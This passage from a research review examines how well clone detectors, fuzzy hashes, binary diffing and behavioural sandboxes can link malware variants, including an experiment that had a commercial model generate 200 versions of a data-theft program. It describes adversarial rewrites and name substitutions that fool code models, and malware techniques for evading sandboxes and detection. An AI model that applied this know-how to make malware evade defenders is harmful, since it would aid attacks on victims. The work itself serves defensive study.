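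Rewriting can lower every score a little, so that true clones fall below a threshold that used to separate them from unrelated pairs. Lowering the threshold then helps, unless true clones and unrelated pairs now get the same scores.

The *area under the curve* (AUC), which does not depend on any threshold, distinguishes these cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen clone pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-clone pair, so 100% means perfect ranking and 50% means chance. On Google Code Jam, seven of the eight token, tree and graph detectors with usable scores had AUCs of at least 95.9% before the rewriting. Afterward, those seven had AUCs between 36.6% and 57.3%, which is roughly chance.

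Xu and colleagues then looked for the threshold that gave each detector its highest F1 on the rewritten code. The best scores for those seven detectors were between 32.7% and 35.0%, up to 27 points higher than at the old threshold. But labeling every pair a clone would also score about 33%, because about a fifth of the pairs in that test are clones.

After the rewriting, ASTNN still ranked OJClone pairs well, with an AUC of 98.1%, but its F1 fell from 97.2% to 73.8%. Using the best threshold raised F1 only to 76.9%. F1 can be modest despite a high AUC because only about 7% of OJClone pairs are clones, so high scores on even a small share of the non-clones greatly reduce precision.

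Jev showed the clearest recovery when its threshold was changed. On rewritten BigCloneBench pairs, its F1 was 38.4% at the standard threshold of 0.5 and 78.4% at the best threshold. Much of that gain is unrelated to rewriting, since Jev scored only 39.7% on the original pairs at the standard threshold. On Google Code Jam, a new threshold raised its F1 from 91.4% to 95.5%, recovering about half of what it had lost to rewriting.

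These figures are upper limits, because Xu and colleagues chose each threshold using the correct answers. An investigator with unlabelled samples would have to set the threshold on other programs and hope that it also works on the samples.

### Training detectors on rewritten code

Developers have tried since at least 2021 to make detectors more robust by training them on the rewrites that defeat them. *Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) paired C programs with rewritten versions of themselves, which is closer to the question of lineage than the test by Xu and colleagues. Its tool, CloneGen, combined 15 operators and searched for combinations that a detector would miss. Two tree-based detectors, ASTNN and TBCCD, had been more than 95% accurate on the original benchmark but missed 40.1% and 32.9%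 of the resulting clones, respectively. After training on clones from CloneGen, they missed 13.2% and 15.8%.

*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) describes ALERT, an attack that changes only names in the code and picks substitutes that look natural to a human reader. It misled a CodeBERT clone detector in 27.8% of attempts. Further training on the misleading examples raised CodeBERT's robustness against ALERT by 88%.

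Both remedies were tested against the tool that had produced their training examples. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-SPT*, tested how well such training carries over to other rewrites. They trained CodeBERT on code changed by four common operators, using either an existing implementation or a stronger one of their own, and tested it against both implementations and 20 new types of rewrite. Training on the existing implementation helped mostly against that implementation, while training on the stronger one helped against both but only slightly against the new types.

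He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, applied the remedy earlier, before training models to find clones. They continued the general training of four code models, including CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, on functions and rewrites made with six operators, applied one at a time. This training used *contrastive learning*, which pulls the embeddings of a function's rewritten versions together and pushes those of different functions apart. The researchers then trained the models to find clones and tested them on code rewritten with all the operators available for its language in combination.

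The score in this test measures how high a program's true clones rank in a search. Rewriting lowered CodeBERT's score on a set of Java programs from 77.3 to 51.2, and the extra training raised its score on the rewritten code to 59.3. Across all the models and datasets, the median gain on rewritten code was 8.1 points, about 30% of the loss from rewriting. The extra training used only Java and Python, yet clone detection on rewritten C++ improved by 3 to 6 points. He and colleagues claim robustness only to the family of rewrites used in training, and they ran each configuration once, so small differences may be noise.

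Trained clone detectors also do worse on functionality missing from their training data, a weakness that rewriting does not cause. Researchers usually split a benchmark at random, so a detector tested on sorting routines, for example, has already seen sorting routines in training. Kitsios and colleagues tested detectors on functionality absent from training. CodeBERT, ASTNN and CodeGrid, which preserves the layout of code on the page, lost an average of 31 points of F1. CodeBERT scored 95.0% in the usual test and 65.7% when they trained it on BigCloneBench and tested it on pairs of answers from the programming forum Stack Overflow. An analyst who receives a new type of malware faces the same problem, because the program may do something that no training pair did.

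Three language models lost only about 3 points when the examples in their prompts came from other functions, although their initial F1 on BigCloneBench was at most 70%. Contrastive learning also helped here, raising CodeBERT from 65.7% to 84.1% on the Stack Overflow pairs and the three trained detectors by an average of 9 points.

### Rewrites that go further than the operators

Xu and colleagues' 51 operators exclude changes to a function's interface (its inputs and outputs), restructuring across several functions, replacing one library with another, and switching to a different algorithm. A language model can make all these changes at once when it rewrites a program from a description. The detectors' losses under the operators therefore probably understate their losses on code rewritten this way.

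*Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on whole software repositories. Coding agents, mostly running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, rewrote 282 real projects, sometimes in a different programming language, and the researchers kept only the versions that passed tests of the original's behaviour. A detector then had to recognise that a rewrite and its source, or two rewrites of one source, had a common origin. The controls were independent projects in the same field, so a detector could not succeed by recognising the task alone.

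UniXcoder, a pretrained code model, scored highest among the detectors that could process the whole benchmark, with an AUC of 0.66. Four simple text and token comparisons all scored below 0.5, meaning they ranked independent projects above true relatives slightly more often than the reverse. Specialised clone detectors, including SourcererCC, scored between 0.50 and 0.63 but could process only part of the benchmark.

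Hu and colleagues also had each detector pick out the source of a rewrite from 20 candidate projects. UniXcoder ranked the true source first in 22% of cases, compared with 5% expected from guessing. Under a stricter standard, the rewrite had to resemble its source more closely than any of the independent projects in the same field did. UniXcoder met this standard in 1% of cases. Picking the nearest candidate can also produce a false match when the true source is absent. In 20 such trials, CodeBERT named a wrong project five times and UniXcoder twice.

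Translation into another language made the task harder, but the detectors also failed without it. On rewrites from Java to Java, UniXcoder's AUC rose to 0.83, yet only 9% of the true pairs passed the stricter standard. With GraphCodeBERT, 50% of the true pairs passed, but so did 24% of the independent projects. The resulting likelihood ratio of about 2 is too weak to support a claim of common origin.

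Much of the similarity that survived seems to come from the task. Hu and colleagues found that a median of 53% of the remaining token overlap came from words in the description of the program's required behaviour. An independent programmer working from the same requirements would probably use many of those words. The researchers checked the projects they treated as independent for signs of copying but could not prove their independence. They also caution that other detectors may still trace the rewrites.

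Training a detector to ignore how a program is written may make it worse at recognising who wrote it. *Lost in the Latent Space* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 embedding models on two searches: finding a solution to the same problem in another programming language, and finding another program by the same contestant. A search succeeded if a correct program appeared among the ten nearest. Models that did better on one search tended to do worse on the other, with a correlation of −0.93. CodeR, which was built for code, found the same problem in 99.6% of searches and the same author in 48.1%. Llama-Embed-8B, a general-purpose model, found the same author in 97.3% and the same problem in 14.2%.

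UniXcoder, the strongest detector in the test by Hu and colleagues, was the worst of the 14 models tested by Sun and colleagues at finding programs that solve the same problem, yet it found a program by the same author in 88.8% of searches. This fits the idea that traces of origin lie in implementation details, but Hu and colleagues tested only three such models. Sun and colleagues also studied human contestants, each with at least 30 programs in the collection. Code from two people who prompt the same language model may contain much less evidence of who wrote the prompts.

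## Comparing compiled programs: binary diffing, fuzzy hashes and observed behaviour

The detectors in the previous section need source code, but defenders often have only an *executable*, the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces. Compiling erases many of the differences that a language model introduces between variants and adds others that come from the build tools rather than the author.

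### What compilation removes and adds

A compiler discards comments, layout and the names of local variables. Renaming variables, which was enough to make CodeBERT reject 21 correct matches, therefore has almost no effect on compiled C code. In a C version of the summing function from the first section, the Type 1 and Type 2 clones would normally compile to the same instructions as the original, given the same compiler and settings. An optimising compiler might do the same for the Type 3 clone, whose control flow has the same shape. The recursive version would probably still differ, although some compilers can turn simple recursion into a loop.

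Some text survives compilation. An executable contains the messages it displays, the addresses it contacts and usually a list of the system functions it calls. Programs for Microsoft's .NET platform also keep the names of classes and methods. Malware written in a scripting language such as PowerShell may never be compiled, in which case the source-code methods still apply.

The same source can also yield very different executables. Compilers reorder instructions, unroll loops and copy short functions into the places that call them, and how far they go depends on their version and settings. For *How Machine Learning Is Solving the Binary Function Similarity Problem*, Marcelli, Graziano and colleagues (2022) compiled 24 libraries with eight compiler versions, five optimisation levels and six processor types, producing 5,489 files from unchanged source code, or about 228 versions of each library.

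Attackers often also run the finished executable through a *packer*, which compresses or encrypts it and attaches a small routine that restores the program in memory when it runs. *On Malware Diversity and Similarity* (Vitale, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the *Family Ties* study, reports two estimates of how many of 66,160 Windows malware samples were packed. A tool that searches for traces of known packers found them in 24% of the samples, while a trained classifier labelled 84% as packed. The true share is probably somewhere in between. Unless an analyst unpacks two such files first, comparing them mostly means comparing the packers' routines and scrambled data.

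### Fuzzy hashes and import hashes

A cryptographic hash turns a file into a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. A *fuzzy hash* gives similar files similar fingerprints. The fuzzy hash ssdeep moves a small window along the file and cuts the file wherever the bytes in the window meet a fixed condition. It reduces each piece to one character and joins the characters into a string. Two files get a score from 0 to 100 based on how many edits it takes to turn one string into the other. Because the position of the cuts depends on the content, inserting a few bytes near the start of a file changes only the pieces around the insertion. If the pieces had a fixed length, every later piece would change too.

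TLSH, from the security company Trend Micro, sorts groups of nearby bytes into counters and records roughly how full each counter is. It then gives the distance between two such records, where 0 means they are identical. Vitale treated two pieces of data as similar if their distance was 30 or less.

An *import hash* is a cryptographic hash of the list of outside functions a Windows program uses, in the order the file lists them, so it can show that two programs match but not how similar they are. Because it ignores the rest of the file, it could in principle link two model-written variants with different code, provided that both use the same functions and were built with the same tools.

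Vitale and colleagues tested eleven such features, one at a time, on the 79,993 labelled samples described earlier. Here, precision is the share of samples that belong to the most common family in their cluster, and recall is the share that fall in their family's largest cluster. The last column gives precision after the researchers put each file built by a known packer, installer or similar tool into its own cluster.

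| Feature | What it compares | Precision | Recall | Precision, packaged files set apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentihash | the whole program except signature data and appended data | 0.997 | 0.026 | 1.000 |
| ssdeep | the whole file | 0.967 | 0.172 | 0.991 |
| pehash | selected header fields | 0.963 | 0.230 | 0.988 |
| TLSH | the whole file | 0.959 | 0.174 | 0.987 |
| Rich header hash | record of the build tools | 0.887 | 0.211 | 0.959 |
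| Import hash | list of imported functions | 0.873 | 0.321 | 0.976 |

The precision figures are inflated because a sample alone in its cluster counts as correct. With ssdeep, 34,866 samples were alone. Among samples grouped with others, precision is about 0.94 for ssdeep and about 0.84 for the import hash. The last column has the same weakness, since the researchers set apart 35,766 files, or 45% of the collection, instead of linking them.

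The import hash makes so many errors because a packed file lists the functions its unpacking routine needs and usually hides the original program's list. The hash's ten largest clusters all mixed families. One consisted of UPX-packed files with 21 imports each, and another of Themida-packed files with only two each. Files in four others had between one and four imports, too few to distinguish even one packer from another. Turning a model-written script into an executable with a popular packaging tool would probably produce the same kind of false match.

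The low recall has a different cause. Samples of one family often differ throughout the file. Vitale split each executable into 12 parts, such as headers, code and resources, and compared these parts between samples of the same family, for 743 families. In 454 families, no part stayed the same across most pairs of samples. Packing alone does not explain this, because known packers were about as common in these families (40% of samples) as in the others (38%).

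The most common source of variation was the *overlay*, extra data at the end of the file that Windows does not load with the program. When Vitale removed the overlays, 28% of the samples became identical to at least one other sample. But 156 of the stripped programs appeared in more than one family, and one appeared in 12. It was the standard shell of a self-extracting 7-Zip archive, and the actual malware had been in the overlay. Removing overlays therefore linked unrelated samples as well as related ones.

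### Clustering by many file features at once

Combining features should help, but the evidence is mixed. In *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means*, Thein, Pitropakis and colleagues (2025) used k-means to group Windows malware from early 2024 by each of three hashes separately. K-means starts from a chosen number of centres, assigns each file to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its files, then repeats the last two steps. The researchers concluded that the import hash performed best, which conflicts with the table above.

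Their evidence for this is weak. They judged the clusters mainly from plots and a score of how well the clusters separated, and did not report how often files in a cluster shared a family. They also left out every file without a valid import table, which favours the import hash. K-means needs coordinates, so they derived them from numeric fields of the ssdeep and TLSH fingerprints, although ssdeep compares its fingerprints by counting edits. Two fingerprints that are close by one measure may be far apart by the other.

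Mocko, Ševcech and Chudá (2025), in *Clustering Malware at Scale*, used up to 2,235 features per file, including byte frequencies, text, imports and section sizes. They reduced these to ten numbers and ran four clustering methods on three collections. The largest had 9.6 million files from a security company and about 9,800 malware families. All three included harmless programs, which most earlier studies had removed.

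Their main measure was *homogeneity*, the share of the uncertainty about a file's label that disappears once its cluster is known. K-means scored highest, with 92.5% on Bodmas (a public collection of 134,435 files), 82.8% on Ember (a larger public collection) and 77.6% on the company's files. DBSCAN, which Hortea and colleagues used, did worse on average, though the researchers found its radius hard to set.

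High homogeneity is easy to get by making many small clusters, and giving each file its own cluster would score 100%. A second measure, *completeness*, is high when files with the same label end up together. The published scores imply a completeness of about 9% on Bodmas and 5% on the company's files. These figures are low partly because all harmless programs share one label, though there is no reason for them to cluster together. Even so, an analyst would find each family spread over many clusters, though a cluster usually contains only one family.

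These collections date from 2021 or earlier and the samples in the thesis from 2022 or earlier, so both contain little or no malware generated by language models. *Malware Clustering in the Wild* (2026), a survey, warns that gaps in the public datasets limit reproducible large-scale tests.

### Matching functions by shape and by calls

An analyst with two files and more time can look at the code itself. A *disassembler* translates machine instructions into readable form and divides the program into functions. A *diffing* tool, such as the popular BinDiff, then matches functions in one program to their counterparts in the other.

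BinDiff begins with functions whose control-flow graphs have a distinctive shape. If a function in program A has 14 blocks, 20 arrows between them and 6 calls to other functions, and only one function in program B has the same numbers, BinDiff pairs the two. Shape is not enough to match short functions, since a program may have forty with three blocks, three arrows and no calls. But if two paired functions each call exactly one function of that shape, BinDiff can pair the functions they call. Each new pair narrows the choice for other functions connected to it by calls. BinDiff then compares the blocks and instructions inside each pair and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1.

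This makes BinDiff insensitive to names and data and tolerant of some reordering. It works well for comparing two versions of a program that an author has edited, because most functions and calls stay the same. A model that writes the program afresh may divide the work into different functions, which leaves BinDiff fewer shared calls to follow from one match to the next. Matches also need weighing, because two unrelated programs that include the same open-source library share that library's functions.

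BinDiff added little to simpler comparisons on real malware. In the thesis, the section containing the program's first instruction was identical in all or nearly all samples of 106 of the 743 families. Vitale ran BinDiff on the other 637 families and found similar code in only seven. In another 37, BinDiff could not disassemble all the samples properly, mainly because the stated starting point led to invalid code. This happens when a hidden loader rebuilds the malware's real code at run time.

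### Learned function similarity

Researchers have tried to overcome compiler differences by training neural networks on many compiled versions of the same functions. Marcelli and colleagues reimplemented the main approaches in 2022 and tested them on the same data, partly because earlier results were hard to reproduce. They noted that only 12 of the 61 methods in *A Survey of Binary Code Similarity* (2019) had a released tool.

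The researchers counted two functions as similar if both came from the same source code, whatever the compiler, settings or processor. The test therefore measures how well a method matches functions despite differences in how they were built, but not whether it can link two programs that a model wrote separately, because their source code differs before compilation. The researchers also made the task easier by turning off inlining, which copies short functions into their callers, and by dropping the 18.2 million of 26.8 million functions that had fewer than five basic blocks.

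A simple fuzzy hash of each function's bytes worked well when the only change was the compiler version (AUC 0.99), the optimisation level (0.92) or the compiler family (0.85, tested on two families). When only the processor type changed, its AUC fell to 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. When everything could vary at once, it was 0.55.

*Graph neural networks* did best in that hardest test. Such a network starts with a description of each block in a function's control-flow graph, here the counts of 200 kinds of instruction. It repeatedly updates each block's description with those of its neighbours, then merges them into one embedding for the function. Its AUC was 0.87, and a variant that processes the two compared functions together did about equally well.

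An analyst searching a large database needs the right function at the top of the list, so Marcelli and colleagues also mixed each true match with 100 unrelated functions. The graph network ranked the match first in 44% of searches, and the fuzzy hash in 9%. Zeek, another neural method, had an AUC of 0.84, close to that of the graph network, but ranked the match first in only 13%. A good AUC is therefore weak evidence that a method can find one related function in a large collection.

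Later work has also tried to remove the compiler's influence before comparing programs. *VexIR2Vec* translates machine code for any processor into a common intermediate language, simplifies it with rules like those of optimising compilers, and then computes embeddings.

Software can also disguise code at this intermediate stage. In *Digital Camouflage*, Böke and Torka (2025) ran 40 C functions, half with a security flaw, through a public tool that scrambles control flow and substitutes equivalent instructions during compilation. They gave the intermediate code to three general-purpose language models, three times each. The models identified flawed functions much less accurately after the scrambling. This is only indirect evidence about linking variants, because the models looked for flaws and did not compare programs.

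Learned scores are also hard to defend in an investigation, because a single number from a neural network doesn't show which detail matched or how rare that detail is. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Binary Code Similarity Analysis using Interpretable Feature Engineering and Lessons Learned*, criticised the field for pursuing higher success rates with uninterpretable methods.

### Grouping by strings

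Text inside an executable is easier to interpret. These strings include error messages, file paths, web addresses and command-line options. A misspelt message like the one in the second section would survive compilation.

In *Rethinking and Exploring String-Based Malware Family Classification in the Era of LLMs*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how far strings alone can identify a malware family. They extracted more than 25 million strings from 4,347 samples in 67 families. They defined a string as *family-specific* if it occurs in samples of only one family in the collection. They filtered these strings, turned them into embeddings and stored them in a database. To classify a new sample, they selected representative strings from it, looked up the nearest entries and chose the family with the highest overall similarity.

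The method named the right family for 40% of samples and had it among its top three for 47%. Choosing at random among 67 families would be right about 1.5% of the time. Filtering helped most, with accuracy at 40% when GPT-3.5 judged which strings were meaningful and 31% when the filter used only frequency. Using a fine-tuned language model instead of the similarity score to make the final choice lowered accuracy slightly, to 37%, because many strings were noise that the model could not interpret.

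Many useful strings are not readable in the file because malware can assemble them piece by piece or decrypt them when needed. Analysis without running the program misses some of these, especially in heavily disguised families such as Formbook. Adding strings from the running program's memory raised accuracy by as much as 400% in some cases.

This was closed-set attribution, so a sample from a new family would still have received one of the 67 names. A string found in only one of the 67 families may also be common outside them, for example if it is a model's usual wording for an error. Strings that the operator has to supply, such as the address of a control server, are better evidence because the model is unlikely to generate the same one for another operator.

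### Grouping by what programs do

Packing malware, compiling it with different settings or switching its algorithms doesn't change the task it performs, so some systems run the malware and compare what it does. *Scalable, Behavior-Based Malware Clustering* (Bayer, Milani Comparetti and colleagues, 2009) describes one such method.

Their system runs each sample in an emulated computer and records its *system calls*, the requests it makes to the operating system. It also labels the data that the operating system returns and tracks these labels as the program copies the data. If the program uses the date in a file name, the system detects that the name will change with every run and doesn't treat it as characteristic. The labels also show when a worm sends a copy of its own code over the network, or when a program searches the list of running processes for antivirus software.

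Raw lists of system calls are a poor basis for comparison because one program may read 256 bytes from a file in a single call, while another may make 256 calls for one byte each. The system converts the list into a *behavioural profile*, which records objects such as files and registry keys (Windows settings) and the operations on them. Both programs then have the same entry, a read of that file. The profile also omits the order of unrelated operations.

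Comparing all pairs among 75,000 profiles would take about 2.8 billion comparisons. Bayer and colleagues avoided this with *locality-sensitive hashing*, which puts similar profiles into the same bucket with high probability, so the system only compares profiles that share a bucket. The system clustered more than 75,000 samples in under three hours, while an earlier system had needed that long for 400. The clusters form through chains of links, so a few false links can merge families. The method's F1 score also dropped sharply when Li and colleagues tried it on new samples.

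Behaviour is the hardest thing to vary because a program's job requires much of it. A model can write the encryption part of a ransomware program in many ways, but every version has to ask the operating system to open the victim's files, read them and write them back. For the same reason, unrelated programs with the same job also behave alike. Vitale and colleagues mention that behavioural clustering can wrongly merge families of downloaders, which are programs that fetch and start other malware.

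The thesis allows a direct comparison of these two effects in an experiment with 67,000 samples, 100 from each of 670 families. A random forest learned either from the files themselves or from their recorded behaviour. The behavioural model recognised 94.5% of ransomware samples as malicious, but its F1 score for naming the ransomware family was only 0.58, compared with 0.84 for the model that used file features. Registry changes accounted for a quarter of the behavioural model's decisions, by a standard measure of importance, when it separated malware from harmless programs, but for under 1% when it named families. Many families change the same settings, for example to start automatically with Windows, so these changes reveal little about which family a program belongs to.

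Across all 670 families, file features gave an F1 of 0.85, behaviour gave 0.70, and the two together gave 0.87. But behaviour identified 114 families without error, against 68 for file features. The difference may come from choices that the malware's task does not require. The number of *mutexes*, markers that malware often sets to avoid infecting the same computer twice, was among the most useful behavioural features for identifying families. If a model writes each variant separately, such details may change every time unless the prompt specifies them.

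### What a sandbox costs and misses

A *sandbox* is an isolated computer, usually a virtual one, on which analysts can run malware safely. Running every sample takes a lot of computing time. Vitale and his co-authors gave each one up to five minutes. Their monitoring more than doubled running time on average, and earlier research had found that malware runs little new code after its first two minutes. AV-TEST and Kaspersky, which both track malware, count more than 450,000 new malicious programs a day. Running each for five minutes would take about 1,560 virtual machines working around the clock.

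Some malware also looks for signs of a sandbox and stays inactive if it finds them. The thesis cites estimates that 40% to 80% of modern malware uses at least one evasive technique. Its sandbox countered common techniques, contained ordinary software and files, and had full internet access. Even so, in more than half of the families, an average of 77% of the samples lacked some of the data on files, registry, services and processes. The behavioural model identified no samples correctly in at least ten families. The experiment had excluded samples that showed no activity, so these results probably overstate how well the approach would work on all incoming samples.

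Missing behaviour can also make unrelated samples look alike. Two programs that stop because their control servers are offline leave similar, nearly empty records, but this is weak evidence of a common source because many other samples fail the same way.

Malware like HONESTCUE is also hard to compare by observed behaviour because it obtains part of its code from a model while it runs. If the model provider has blocked the attacker's account, the sandbox records little beyond a failed request. If the request succeeds, the sandbox records one version of the generated code, and the next run of the same file may produce another.

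## Experiments that generate the same program many times

Researchers can measure how much such versions differ by asking a model for the same program many times and comparing the results. Hortea and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their program imitates data theft: it finds files on a computer, encrypts them and sends them to a server. They generated it 200 times and kept only versions that passed tests of its behavior.

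### Two hundred versions of one program

Each version is split into four code files. Three of them find, encrypt and transmit the data, and an integration script runs those three in order. The code is in Lua, a small scripting language that needs no compiling, so scanners examine the text as the model wrote it. The researchers ran everything in an isolated environment on invented files, with the receiving server on the same machine.

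A second copy of the model wrote tests for the first three parts, and the first copy repaired code that failed. An ordinary script then ran the complete program, decrypted the data that arrived and compared it with the original files.

Hortea and colleagues generated 100 *plain* versions using instructions that described only what each part had to do. These versions show how much a model's output varies when it isn't asked to vary. For the other 100, the *varied* versions, they also told the model to make each one different from earlier versions and gave it a summary of those versions.

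A working program cost $0.41 in the plain runs and $0.73 in the varied runs, after the provider's discount for input it had already processed. At list prices, the costs were $0.44 and $1.16. These figures exclude the calls that wrote the tests. Even at several times these prices, an attacker could afford a new version for every victim.

### How far apart the versions are

Hortea and colleagues removed comments, blank lines and indentation, then compared the versions part by part. They used two of the distances described in the first section: tree edit distance, which compares structure, and the cosine distance between embeddings from the code model UniXcoder, which should be small when two programs do similar things.

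Distances in the table are means over the 4,950 pairs in each group of 100. "Noise" is the share of varied versions that DBSCAN, a density-based clustering method, left ungrouped using tree distance. The last column is the number of clusters DBSCAN found among the varied versions using embedding distance.

| Part | Tree distance, plain | Tree distance, varied | Noise, varied | Embedding distance, plain | Embedding distance, varied | Embedding clusters, varied |
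|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File search | 0.35 | 0.38 | 93% | 0.065 | 0.076 | 1 |
| Encryption | 0.38 | 0.43 | 88% | 0.120 | 0.108 | 1 |
| Transmission | 0.24 | 0.26 | 2% | 0.171 | 0.099 | 1 |
| Integration | 0.09 | 0.38 | 90% | 0.025 | 0.144 | 2 |

The plain versions already differ a good deal in structure. Of the 100 file-search parts, 60 call themselves on each subfolder and 40 keep a list of folders still to visit. The encryption parts are 60 to 305 lines long. Most (89) use a Feistel network, a standard design that splits each block of data into halves and scrambles them in turn.

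Asking for variety changed some parts much more than others. The mean tree distance between file-search parts rose by only 0.03. In the encryption part, 68% of the varied versions use designs that no plain version has, and every pair is at least 0.26 apart. The integration scripts changed most, going from nearly a single template to being about as far apart as the file-search parts.

Noise of 88% to 93% does not prove that a defender would be unable to group these programs. Among the varied file-search parts, 93% noise leaves seven programs in two clusters, so three or four in each. Hortea and colleagues chose the radius that separates the clusters best, and this method can favour a few near-duplicates over one loose group of 100. In the transmission part, noise fell from 81% among the plain versions to 2% among the varied ones, but the chosen radius also grew from 0.05 to 0.35, so the two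 noise figures are hardly comparable.

DBSCAN was also run on only one group of 100 relatives at a time. That can show whether a family falls into subgroups, but not whether it is distinguishable from other code. A mean distance of 0.38 between relatives would be no obstacle to linking them if unrelated Lua scripts were typically 0.7 apart, but it would be a serious one if they were typically 0.4 apart. The study does not report the distance between unrelated scripts.

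### One tight cluster can help a defender

In three of the four parts, clustering by embedding distance did not split the varied versions into two or more clusters at any radius between 0.05 and 0.90. A single tight cluster is the best possible result for linking a family, provided that unrelated code falls outside it, because the defender doesn't need to tell the family's members apart. Hortea and colleagues instead count the result as a loss for defenders, because the code model's embeddings don't separate the variants.

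On this reading, asking for variety made three of the parts easier to link. The plain versions formed two embedding clusters in the file-search part and three each in encryption and transmission, so embeddings would have split them into more groups than the varied versions. The transmission part shows why. When Hortea and colleagues asked for variety, 92% of the versions adopted the same new encoding and 99% sent the data in chunks, so the model had largely replaced one pattern with another.

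None of the tests included an unrelated program, harmless or malicious, so it is unknown whether unrelated code would fall outside the cluster. The result would look the same if UniXcoder gave nearly the same numbers to every Lua script. The study has some evidence against that extreme case, because file-search scripts written by a much smaller model were 0.416 apart on average by the same measure. However, much of that code was defective, and ordinary working scripts may lie closer together.

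*From Theory to Practice* (2026) used one prompt to generate two datasets of code from each of three models, GPT-4o, Llama and Claude, and compared the datasets with CodeBERT. For Java, the cosine similarity was 0.9938 between the two GPT-4o datasets and 0.9936 between a GPT-4o dataset and a Claude dataset. Changing the model made almost no difference, so an analyst who saw only the high similarity could easily and mistakenly infer a common source. Comparing whole datasets probably hides differences between individual programs, and CodeBERT's scores are not on the same scale as UniXcoder's. But UniXcoder did poorly in Hu and colleagues' test, which included independent projects.

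Adding controls would have cost about $1,300 at list price, enough for the model to write the roughly 3,000 unrelated programs needed to show a false-match rate below 0.1%. It would be harder to imitate requests from people with no connection to one another.

### Patterns that every version shares

Hortea and colleagues also looked for signatures. They split each part into tokens and collected every run of one to ten consecutive tokens. They discarded runs made up entirely of Lua keywords, operators and names from the standard library, since these occur in any Lua script. For each part, they then looked for the smallest set of runs that would detect all 100 versions.

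In the transmission and integration parts, one run was enough at every length for both plain and varied versions. The other two parts needed at most three runs. The researchers also state that one signature catches every program. That is true of complete programs, since each contains an integration script, but a defender who recovered only the encryption file might need all three patterns.

The runs that all versions share come from the places where the program's parts connect, such as the line that loads the encryption part from a file called cipher.lua and the name of the transmission function with its three inputs. Hortea and colleagues attribute this to the model treating these connections as immutable. A simpler explanation is that the instructions fixed them and the tests enforced them. The instructions specified the function names, the order of the command-line arguments, a pause of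 0.2 seconds between files and the status messages. The tests called the functions by name and read the messages. A version that changed a function name or a message would have failed and never entered the sample, so the 100% detection rate follows from the design of the experiment.

These shared runs are still good evidence of prompt lineage, because the text of the instructions reappears in the code. Another customer of the same model, with a different specification, would have little reason to choose the same combination of file names, function inputs and status messages. Any one of these alone is weaker evidence, since many programmers might call a file cipher.lua.

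The model added some details that nobody had requested. In 22 of the plain encryption parts, the code discards the first 768 bytes of the old RC4 cipher's random-looking stream, a standard precaution. In the file-search part, 23% of the plain versions limit how deep the search goes and 17% sort the results. Such additions are at best evidence of a shared generator, and they are unreliable. If the RC4 precaution appears independently in 22% of versions, two versions from the same prompt both have it only about 5% of the time. The depth limits and sorting disappeared in the varied versions.

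### How often the patterns would match ordinary code

Hortea and colleagues did not try their patterns on any other code. Their only guard against false matches was to discard sequences of built-in words. This filter keeps single tokens that unrelated programmers might well use, such as an ordinary function name. They also chose the patterns after seeing all 100 versions and held none back for validation, though this matters less when the tests guarantee that every new version will contain the fixed text.

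In *AutoPYara*, Ninan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured false matches for a related method. They tested two tools that automatically write detection rules in YARA, a standard format for malware signatures. Both tools look for byte sequences that are common in a group of malware files and leave out those that are frequent in harmless software. The tests used about 71,000 malicious and 22,000 harmless Windows files that an antivirus company had collected from customers.

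The result depended on how alike the files in a group were. When a fuzzy hash grouped the files, the rules matched about 1% of harmless files. When the groups were families named by antivirus products, the rules matched between 20% and 54% of harmless files, depending on the tool and its filter. Changing the number of subgroups lowered the rates to 0.2% for the tight groups and 3% to 13% for the named families. Ninan and colleagues explain that files in a named family can have conflicting patterns, which forces the rules to be more generic.

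These rates do not carry over directly between compiled Windows programs and Lua scripts. In a family of model-written variants, most of the code differs from one version to the next, as in a mixed family, but the fixed text repeats exactly, as in a tight one. A rule that requires several fixed details should raise far fewer false alarms than one that matches a single name.

Hortea and colleagues conclude that fuzzy hashes remain effective too, but they did not test any. A fuzzy hash compares whole files, so a few fixed lines may not be enough to match the variants. The varied integration scripts run from 93 to 246 lines, and most of their text differs.

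### Why broken code scores as diverse

Hortea and colleagues tested whether an attacker could do without a commercial model by giving the file-search task to seven small models that can run on an ordinary computer. The models had between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The five smallest never produced a working program. The second largest succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, and the largest, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, succeeded in 126 of 2,480, or 5.1%.

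Those 126 programs looked more diverse than Claude's. Their mean tree distance was 0.452, compared with 0.35 for Claude's plain versions, and their mean embedding distance was 0.416, compared with 0.065. The researchers read the code and found stray English text in the middle of files, calls to nonexistent library functions, and unclosed blocks. Each program had different defects, which both measures count as differences.

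This explanation doesn't quite fit the claim that the 126 programs worked. A Lua file with an unclosed block won't run, so either the tests were lenient or some of the examples came from failed attempts. Either way, we can learn little about variants from a distance until someone has confirmed that the programs do the same job.

### Uniform output on ordinary programming tasks

Researchers who study harmless code have measured the same thing, often with more models and with unrelated programs for comparison. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied whether one model-written version of a program would work when another failed. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded the 40.8% of programs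 that failed basic tests, partly because broken code would have inflated the diversity figures.

Programs were compared with CodeBLEU, which scores similarity from 0 to 1 based on shared token sequences, syntax trees and data flow. In C++, two solutions to the same problem had a mean similarity of 0.76 when the same model wrote both and 0.55 when different models did. Consistency varied by model, with a similarity of 0.88 among Gemma 3's solutions and 0.67 among Qwen2.5's. The gap between same-model and different-model pairs was largest for token sequences, which suggests that each model reuses its own templates.

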